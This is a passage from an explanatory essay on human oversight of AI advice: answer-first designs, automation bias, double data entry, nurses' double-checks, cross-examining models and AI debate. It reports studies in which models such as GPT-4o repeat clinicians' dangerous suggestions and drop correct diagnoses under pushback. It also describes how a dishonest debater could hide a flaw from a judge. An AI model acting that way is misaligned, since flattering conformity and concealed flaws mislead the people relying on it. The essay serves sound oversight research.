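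People didn't get a second look at the pairs behind the 19 errors in the top row, because they had made the same mistake as the AI. Those errors brought the catch rate down to 62%, compared with 72% when the AI's verdict was visible from the start. Across all pairs, people who answered first accepted more of the AI's errors and rejected fewer of its correct answers. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, that holds only for pairs on which people saw the advice.

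The two studies therefore found shifts in opposite directions:

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, AI shown immediately | 62% | 4% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| X-rays, own answer first | 66% | 6% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Faces, AI shown immediately | 72% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Faces, own answer first | 62% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

A plausible explanation is that the radiologists held on to their first answers, while the face matchers gave theirs up in 44% of disagreements. Someone who sticks to their first answer objects to the AI more often, whether or not the AI is right. Unlike the radiologists, the face matchers were not experts, and people who know less than the AI have more reason to defer to it, even after recording a guess. Answering first did not noticeably improve sensitivity in either study. The evidence is thin, since each face matcher saw only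 three AI errors per condition.

People and the AI shared more mistakes than chance would predict. People's first answers were wrong on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, but on only 11% of those it got right. Some pairs of faces are probably hard for everyone, so people who answer independently can still make the same errors as the AI. A yes-or-no question makes this worse because two wrong answers are always identical, whereas a physician and an AI that both misdiagnose a patient may name different diseases, which would prompt another look.

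Kokje and colleagues' other two experiments let people choose when to get help. In one, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so on about 27% of face pairs. They followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. They presumably asked because they were unsure, which would also make a wrong verdict hard to reject. In the other experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could request a score for how similar the faces were. Those who requested it tended to distrust the verdict and rejected correct verdicts more often. Neither arrangement improved overall accuracy.

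### Changing an answer after seeing the AI's

Both of those AI systems were right more than 90% of the time. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a much less accurate one, which was right on 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three examinations. They answered first, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally its answer.

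| | AI right: before | AI right: after | AI wrong: before | AI wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44% | 57% | 59% | 49% |
| Qualified radiographers | 51% | 65% | 69% | 64% |

Even after giving their own answer, people still followed the AI when it was wrong, and students lost about twice as much accuracy as qualified staff. But this drop could be due to chance, since only the gain when the AI was right was statistically significant.

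The before and after scores also measure slightly different things, because participants gave their first answers on one image at a time and their last answers on the whole examination. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the other images. If so, the table understates the harm done by wrong verdicts. All the participants answered before seeing the AI's verdict, so the study can't show whether seeing it immediately would have lowered their accuracy more.

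In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents grade how suspicious 223 breasts looked on mammograms. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images with their original grades and an AI's assessment. They changed 216 of 2,230 grades. Of those changes, 131 moved closer to the grade that two experts had agreed on and 80 moved further away. The residents' original grades had exactly matched the experts' less than half the time, so many of the grades they left unchanged still differed from the experts'.

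The AI affected the residents' confidence more than their grades. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings, a resident changed only the confidence rating, and in 83% of these the resident's stated reason was that they trusted the AI over their initial judgment. Agreement with an independent AI is some reason to be more confident, but both can make the same mistake, as the face-matching results show. Rereading the images might also have raised confidence, and no group reread them without the AI.

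### Physicians who saw GPT-4's answer before or after their own

The best-known trial of who should answer first used harder problems. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to one of two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians completed 254 written cases, each describing a real patient's history, examination and test results.

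In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, then pasted in both the case and their answers. GPT-4 replied with its own analysis and a comparison with theirs, and the physicians then kept or revised their answers. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

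| | Average score | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |

The 75% is the AI-second group's score before they consulted GPT-4. Scores were clearly higher with both ways of using the AI, but the three-point difference between the two was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).

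The AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient. Its advantage was 8.9% (interval 1.1% to 16%), or about a third of a point on a four-point scale. This result is less secure than it looks because it was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test treated each case as independent although most physicians had completed several.

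The 57-second difference in time was not significant either. Six physicians, all in the AI-second group, hadn't followed the instructions; some had pasted in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised the AI-second average to 723 seconds and the difference to 92 seconds, which was significant. At those speeds, a physician would finish 5.7 cases an hour with the AI first and 5.0 with the AI second. But excluding people from only one group loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because those six may have differed from the rest in other ways.

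The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, reports the same main results but draws more cautious conclusions. It describes the trial as exploratory and the results as a source of hypotheses to test, and notes that the trial was large enough to detect a ten-point difference between the groups but not a three-point one.

The main limitation for oversight is that Everett and colleagues did not plant any AI errors. GPT-4 averaged 87% on its own, well above the physicians' unaided 75%, so a physician who followed it closely would usually do better. The trial therefore measured how much people benefit from a good adviser, and an adviser that was often wrong could have reversed the ranking. In the one recorded catch, a physician in the AI-first group objected when GPT-4 stated that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) had a fever,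 but a single incident can't show which order helps people notice errors.

The AI-second physicians did use the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They may have scored lower than the AI-first group because they were reluctant to abandon what they had written. But GPT-4 may also have given them worse advice, because it had already seen their answers.

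### When the AI sees the person's answer

Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. To check whether it had, they compared GPT-4's output from 29 cases in each group with the AI-second physicians' original answers. GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen those answers and in 3% when it hadn't.

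This defeats much of the purpose of answering first. The physician answered independently, but her answer then influenced the AI's. If she overlooked a disease, the AI became more likely to overlook it too, and she would then take its agreement as a second opinion.

A follow-up study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), gave eight AI models, at various reasoning settings, 61 published cases with and without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to list it, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and essentially zero for Gemini 3 Pro when it had more time to reason. The models also repeated some of the clinician's dangerous suggestions. Of the next steps that experts had rated potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78%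 at least once over 20 attempts per case, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a clinician argues with the AI, as an overseer might after noticing a disagreement. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it always switched. But it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Clinicians could therefore learn almost nothing about who was right from winning an argument with GPT-4o. GPT-5 with reasoning gave way in 26–28% of cases when it was wrong and 6–7% when it was right. It was harder to correct, but its giving way was better evidence that it had been mistaken.

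For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before telling it what the clinician thinks. The clinician can write her own answer while the software withholds the AI's, so that neither has seen the other's before the two are compared. In the AI-second group, the software could have sent GPT-4 the case alone and added the physician's answer only after GPT-4 had replied. If the AI must see the clinician's reasoning, telling it that she is unsure also helps. When this was done with GPT-5 without reasoning, the model regained the accuracy it had lost to misleading input.

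### An alert after the radiologist finds nothing

German breast screening has used a version of having the person answer first on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If a radiologist using the AI software judged the mammograms unsuspicious but the AI rated them highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

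At least one radiologist used the software to read the images of 260,739 women. The alert appeared 2,233 times, for less than 1% of them, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. After further discussion, 541 of the women with accepted alerts returned for more tests, and 204 had cancer. These made up 12% of the cancers found in this group, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

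These radiologists changed their minds in 48% of disagreements, compared with 5% for the veterinary radiologists. The alerts were rare and pointed to a specific place, which may have made them harder to dismiss. They were also worth a second look, because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary discussion. Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, since the study counted only the cancers that screening found.

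With the safety net, the AI checks the radiologist, which is the reverse of an overseer's job. When the AI misses a cancer, no alert appears, and the radiologist has to find it alone. The software may make that harder by also labeling examinations "normal" before the radiologist opens them if the AI rates them clearly unsuspicious. In effect, the AI answers first for more than half of examinations.

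Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that label, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists didn't see the label, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated the same way, or 23 per 100,000. Those who could see the label may have looked less carefully. The median reading time was 16 seconds for labelled examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a label nor an alert, although easy images would take less time anyway. The difference in cancers found is a warning sign, but the counts are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, so it doesn't measure the label's effect.

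The same problem affects PRAIM's main result because the study was observational. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they used it more for easy cases. The AI rated 59% of examinations normal in the group read with the software and 53% in the group read without it. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 6.0 without it. Eisemann and colleagues then adjusted for the AI's rating and for which radiologists had read the images, which changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the adjustment being right. They repeated the analysis with a fake intervention that should have had no effect, and the estimated effect was only 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the uncertainty ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a sizeable bias. Vara, which makes the software,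 employed some of the researchers.

Unlike experiments with planted errors or paid volunteers, an observational study like PRAIM can show how people use a tool in ordinary work, how often they accept its alerts and what happens to the patients afterwards. But it gives much weaker evidence that the tool caused the extra detections. PRAIM also can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the labels, because radiologists who used the software got both. No group saw the suspicious regions marked before reading the images, so the study doesn't show whether holding the marks back helped. A trial could test this by randomly choosing, for each examination, whether the same marks appear before or after the radiologist's first reading.

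## How other trades check work: doing it again compared with looking it over

Clerks, nurses and control-room operators had to choose between redoing work and looking it over long before radiologists had AI software. Some experiments on their work compare the two methods more cleanly than the AI studies do, because the researchers knew where the errors were and could vary how people checked for them.

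### Typing the data twice

Before researchers can analyse paper questionnaires, someone has to type the answers into a computer. The typist can check her work by comparing the screen with the paper by eye, which is a form of review. Or she can type everything a second time and have software list the cells where the two versions differ. Data managers call this double entry, and it is a form of reconstruction.

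Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, visual checking or single entry with no check. Each student typed 30 data sheets. Students who checked by eye left about 31 times as many errors (2,958% more) as those who typed everything twice. The visual checkers did not do significantly better than students who hadn't checked.

Earlier results from the same laboratory show the errors made and minutes taken with the same three methods. The 215 students each had 1,260 entries to type.

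| | Single entry | Visual checking | Double entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors left | 11.59 | 10.21 | 0.38 |
| Average minutes taken | 30.6 | 37.2 | 48.1 |

If all three groups made the same number of mistakes at first, visual checking removed about 12% of them and double entry about 97%. Double entry took longest, but it removed 0.64 errors per extra minute, compared with 0.21 for visual checking. The 12% may slightly understate the effect of visual checking, because the single-entry group was told to put accuracy before speed, while students who expected to check their work may have typed less carefully.

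The large difference comes from how each method brings an error to the typist's attention. Suppose the paper says 3 and she types 8. If she checks by eye, she has to notice that 8 among more than a thousand entries that are nearly all correct, with no hint of where to look. If she types the sheet again and enters 3 this time, the software marks the cell, and she looks at the paper to see which number is right. She can be inattentive throughout and still catch the error, provided she doesn't make the same slip twice.

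The second typing probably accounts for most of double entry's advantage, though the software also flagged impossible values, such as a 7 on a five-point scale. Thirteen of the 215 students made especially serious mistakes, such as typing whole sets of answers in the wrong order, and only five of them entered many impossible values. Eight of the 13 had checked by eye, and none had used double entry.

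None of these students had done data entry before, and experienced staff can do much better when checking by eye. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003) compared the share of errors caught by reading aloud and by double entry. In the reading-aloud method, one person reads out the typed data while another follows along on the original form. Two operators at Japan's kidney transplant registry typed 560 forms with 104,720 fields and made 358 errors. The researchers tried both methods with the operator who had typed the data and with a different one.

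| | Same operator | Different operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Typing again | 69.0% | 88.3% |

Typing again raised the catch rate by about 29 percentage points, whether the same operator or a different one did it. Using a different operator raised it by 19 or 20 points with either method, so the two benefits seem to be separate and to add together. One person typing twice also caught more errors than a second person who only compared, which is a reason to doubt that adding a second reviewer is as good as having the first one redo the work. Double entry took 74.8 hours in total, compared with 57.9 for reading aloud.

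Even two operators weren't fully independent. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the second operator would have mistyped only about 0.34% of the fields the first got wrong, or roughly one of the 358. Double entry by a different operator missed about 42. Bad handwriting could explain some of these, since both operators could misread it in the same way. The operators may also have noticed some mismatches and resolved them wrongly.

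Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, found that people sometimes resolve mismatches wrongly. They planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to correct them. Double entry, in which software flags differences between two entries of the same data, was again much more accurate than the other methods. But whenever students using it left an error, they had made the two entries match without getting the right value from the paper copy, sometimes adding a new mistake.

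Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (2023) describes a version that clinical researchers already use, in which two people type the data independently and a third resolves their differences. A radiologist whose finding conflicts with the AI's could easily do what the students did and change her report to match the AI's without looking at the scan again.

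Whether double entry is worth the time depends on how much the errors would affect the results. Of Barchard and Pace's visual checkers, 66% got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items agree. Some values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. But in four trials of a drug for intestinal worms, *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced typing errors but had little effect on estimates of how common infections were or how well the drug worked.

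### When the second nurse already knows the answer

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Suppose a doctor orders 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and prepares 315 mg. If she tells her colleague "21 kilos, so 315", the colleague can do the multiplication, agree with it and sign. A colleague who calculates the dose from the chart gets 180 mg, and the two nurses then have to explain the discrepancy.

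When a second nurse checks a medicine, researchers call the check "primed" if the first nurse has passed on details that could influence her, and "independent" if not. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, recommends that the second nurse check the dose from the original order, compare it with the prepared medicine, and look at her colleague's check only after finishing her own.

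Nurses rarely check each other's work independently, even when the rules require it. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy explained at length that nurses must not share details before a check. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, 36 got an independent one and 3,296 got a primed one, in which one nurse shared details with the other first. The other 231 got an incomplete check or none.

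A reviewer then looked for errors by comparing what the patients received with their records, without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the rest. These rates include any departure from the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, even if it endangered no one. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval is consistent with a useful benefit or a slight harm, and it is wide partly because so few doses went without a check.

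Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing a day, or 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

The same observers saw a more encouraging result for 1,577 doses that didn't require a second check. Nurses asked for one anyway for 416 of them, and those had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. A check may help more when a nurse asks for it because she is unsure, and nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so the nurses who asked may have been more careful.

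These observations are good evidence that primed checks do little, but only 43 of the 5,140 doses had an independent check, far too few to analyse. Experiments haven't settled how well independent checks work either. In one simulation, 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses prepared medicines with errors planted in the task. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check identified errors, compared with 2 of the 22 assigned to single-check. The difference is large, but with so few pairs it could be chance, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence. In some pairs, a nurse voiced a concern and her colleague wrongly reassured her.

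*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), which draws on interviews and observations on children's wards, helps explain why primed checks are so common. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the wards had too few staff and too little time for full checks, and a primed check satisfied the rule. Some nurses also considered a second check pointless for familiar medicines. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She was probably correct about nearly every dose. An overseer whose AI has been right all week can reason the same way, but that reasoning will fail when the AI makes a mistake.

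### Taking back the controls

Doing a task by hand for a while may help people catch errors in work they don't redo. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while also watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines.

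In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been missing too many failures took over. Control groups left the automation on throughout. During the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups were poor at detecting its failures. Both groups that used manual control detected significantly more failures afterward.

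Poor performers often improve somewhat without any help, which could explain part of the gain in the group where only they took over, but not the gain in the group where everyone did. The control groups also make this experiment more informative than some later ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed research on automation that does more or less of a task as circumstances change, and pointed out that several experiments compared such automation only with manual work. Any benefit in those experiments could have come from having automation at all.

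Manual control may have helped by reminding people how the engine readings normally behave. If so, this is promising for AI oversight, because an overseer could reconstruct a few cases and be better at reviewing the rest. But the change of activity alone may have made people more alert. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), 40 people did similar tasks while the automation's reliability either stayed the same or switched between low and high every ten minutes. They were much worse at detecting failures when it stayed the same. Nobody took over the automated task, so variety alone seems to have made a difference.

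A better test of whether the manual work itself helps would give one group ten minutes of manual control and another ten minutes of an unrelated task. The cognitive forcing experiments raise the same question, because a 30-second wait did about as well as answering first.

According to the NRC, the nuclear reactor designer NuScale planned to have operators periodically do automated tasks by hand. NuScale wanted to keep the operators from losing their skills, but Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that the practice might also make them better at spotting when the automation fails.

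### What people learn from seeing automation fail

Employers can also let people experience failures during training. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a series of experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an automated aid diagnoses the fault. The operator can usually verify the diagnosis by clicking on two to four readings, each of which stays on screen for ten seconds. The clicks show the researchers what people checked, without having to ask them.

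In one experiment from 2008, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from a diagnostic aid, and in another, 75% did. Most of those who accepted it had not checked all the readings they needed. Only a minority of the people who had checked everything accepted it. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were especially likely to skip checks.

People who have seen an aid fail get better at catching that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people with a diagnostic aid. Some experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those in the first group watched more closely for missed alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and accepted wrong ones just as readily. An overseer who has seen an AI invent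 a legal citation may likewise start looking up every citation but still not check the AI's arithmetic.

The life-support experiments also help identify which work the overseer should do herself. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three: an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended repairs, and one that carried out the repairs after the student approved them. Automation bias did not depend on which aid students had. Students who planned and carried out every repair themselves therefore did more work but were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, because that work began after they had accepted it. Other experiments, including one in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft, have found more bias with more automation. Still, an overseer can edit, format and file an AI's report without testing its conclusion.

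A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues showed that opening the right readings isn't always enough. Some people saw information that contradicted the aid and discounted it. Others seemed to look at it without taking it in. Double entry protects against this second problem because software flags the contradiction, while the life-support operators had to notice it themselves.

### Why double entry is hard to copy for AI

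In double entry, the clerk produces a second version from the original paper, and software finds the differences. The primed second nurse instead started from her colleague's result and had to notice any conflict herself. The flight simulation improved people's later monitoring without giving them a second version of anything.

An overseer can often produce a second version of the AI's work, but software may not be able to compare the two. When two clerks copy a form correctly, their data are identical, but two lawyers' correct summaries of a contract will differ in almost every sentence. Software that flagged every difference would flag good and bad summaries alike. Somebody would have to decide which differences mattered, which requires the attention and judgment that double entry made unnecessary.

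The lawyer could avoid part of this problem by writing down only the facts that have one right answer. If she records a notice period of 30 days and the AI's summary gives 90, software can flag the conflict. This would also take her less time than writing a whole summary. But the comparison covers only the facts she chose, so it won't reveal that the AI left out an unusual clause she hadn't thought to look for.

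Clerks can also settle disagreements by checking the paper. When a radiologist's reading of a faint shadow differs from an AI's, rechecking the scan may not settle which is right. Another test or the patient's later history sometimes does, but it may come too late for the decision.

As in the face-matching experiment, errors that the overseer shares with the AI produce no mismatch. If a form gives the wrong date for a transplant, both of the registry's operators will copy the wrong date, and going back to the form won't reveal the mistake. An overseer and an AI can likewise agree on a wrong answer because they relied on the same mistaken hospital record or learned the same outdated rule.

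Finally, the second clerk can do the job about as well as the first. When both clerks make very few mistakes, the first is wrong in about half of their mismatches, so each mismatch is worth checking. But when an overseer is much less accurate than the AI, as in the DocBot example, most of their disagreements will come from her own mistakes, and she has to find the AI's few errors by rechecking questions she often gets wrong.

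## Experiments with overseers who know less than the AI

An overseer who can't solve a problem can still write down an answer before seeing the AI's, but her answer will be close to a guess. If she is right on 55% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, a disagreement raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 25% to 29%. If she were right on 95%, a disagreement would raise it to 86%.

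An overseer who knows less than the AI may still be able to reconstruct parts of its solution, for instance by looking up a term or recalculating a sum. Whether that helps her catch errors depends on how much she can learn about the whole solution from those parts.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with people who mostly knew little about the subjects involved. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a logic-based grammar.

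In the first experiment, 192 people answered one question on each subject. They gave the probability that each answer was right, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and gave a new probability. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and people knew that it was usually but not always right. They couldn't use outside sources, but they received advice on cross-examining the model, such as restarting the conversation and rephrasing the question.

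People were right on 55% of the questions before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. If they had accepted all its answers, they would have been right on 75%.

The published results also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 ended up right, a catch rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that people rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, so sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.6.

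Even that overstates how well people spotted errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave arguments for the right answer during the conversation, so people only had to believe them. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. These are encouraging examples of partial reconstruction, but Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

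Before questioning the model, half the participants also read arguments it had written for both answers. This resembles the instruction to "consider the opposite", except that the AI writes the opposing arguments. The arguments reduced the model's influence. For someone who began undecided, the average shift would have raised confidence in the model's answer to about 74%, compared with 83% without the arguments.

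People who saw both arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. They also made people's stated probabilities less accurate on average, probably because the model was right three-quarters of the time, so high confidence in it was usually closer to the truth.

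### Twenty minutes of research on each question

The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave another probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the freelancers also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

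The guidance didn't help. People with it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without it answered 74% correctly. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse (72% against 74%). That gap disappeared among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer and were told more clearly that they could stop early or keep going. Weak guidance may partly explain the result, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

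More worryingly, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. One question suggests how this could happen. People had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed only in one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. GPT-4's guidance included checking that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both sentences opened with those words, so confirming their meaning would have shown that GPT-4 was right about something without giving any evidence for either answer.

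Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. An overseer who can reconstruct only part of an answer should therefore choose a part that would look different if the AI were wrong. In this case, she should look up *klaku* and *krixa*, which the guidance listed first.

Another ten freelancers reconstructed the answers from scratch, without seeing an AI's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%.

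The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in this group and only 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answers without guidance. Since anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored exactly 75%, the narrow spread suggests that most of the second group largely followed its answers. Seeing the answers may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones. But ten people who weren't part of the random assignment are too few to establish this.

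The result also suggests that these overseers were more capable than their initial guesses indicated. With 20 minutes and a search engine, they could do about as well as GPT-4. With the same time and tools, they won't match an AI whose answers take an expert weeks to work out.

### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to an AI model before answering hard multiple-choice questions did better than the model alone or people without it. Some of the questions tested factual knowledge, and others tested comprehension of a long text. People seemed to get useful information from the model without simply believing it.

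Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations were associated with worse results on the factual questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation, as they might when cross-examining the model, were also less likely to be right. Neither pattern appeared on the reading questions.

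One possible explanation is that people answered the factual questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. A person knows the answers to 30, including nine that the model gets wrong. If she answers those 30 herself and copies the model on the other 70, she gets 79 right without evaluating any of its arguments. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question she can.

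The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions probably lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, even if the conversations help. But if they did, that would explain why Recchia and colleagues, who chose subjects that few of their participants knew, found no such advantage over the model alone.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who then helped lead alignment research at OpenAI, defended this idea in 2022 with examples from many fields, such as a shopper who can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either.

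If this is generally true, an overseer should design a test that a wrong answer would fail rather than try to solve the AI's problem. Someone who can't write a program to sort a million names can still check that the names are in alphabetical order and that none are missing. Designing this check is a form of reconstruction, since she has to work out for herself what a correct result would look like, but it takes far less skill than writing the program.

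However, the shopper can only compare what she can observe, so she won't discover a faulty battery that will catch fire in two years. For some problems, checking a solution is even harder than producing one. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop.

Accepting an answer also takes more work than rejecting it. An overseer can reject a 40-step proof after finding one bad step, but she has to check all 40 to accept it. If one step is bad and she has time to check five at random, she has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

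Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which AI models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could write a correct one for the same problem. People may not have this difficulty, but an overseer who does should write her own program, run both on thousands of inputs and investigate where the outputs differ. Software can find those differences for her, as it does in double entry.

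Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that an overseer who can't write the program needs more than a clearer explanation. They rewrote AI explanations to help AI judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Changing the style didn't help, and neither did wording that better reflected the model's confidence. Two methods worked, and both added information from outside the explanation. One, for mathematics, compared the solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem and used inconsistencies to expose errors. The other, for factual questions, added the results of an external fact-check.

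### Using a second AI to find the disputed step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. If each AI points out the other's mistakes, the person doesn't have to find them alone.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices in several currencies. The overseer doesn't have time to redo the whole sum, so she asks each AI for the subtotal of the first 512. If the subtotals differ, she looks for the disagreement in that half, and otherwise she looks in the other half. After ten halvings, one invoice remains, and she can convert it herself to see which AI got it wrong, which is about a thousandth of the work of redoing the sum. The other AI may still have made mistakes elsewhere, and if both AIs had made the same mistake, she would have had no disagreement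 to follow.

Irving and colleagues made this argument in general mathematical terms. They showed that with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge checked a single AI's argument instead, she could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

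Real arguments may not be easy to split into small parts that a judge can check. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could make a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to give the judge a specific step to check. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a modified form of debate to reduce this problem, though their work is theoretical.

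### How people judge debates

Early experiments on human judges had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a passage they couldn't read in full. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues ran debates in which only the debaters could see the passage, and judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debaters in such experiments can quote the passage, so judges can examine some evidence as well as the arguments.

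More recent experiments have used AI debaters on subjects outside the judges' expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments about scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. All the judges chose between two statements, then either read a short debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as both debaters and as the adviser.

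| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
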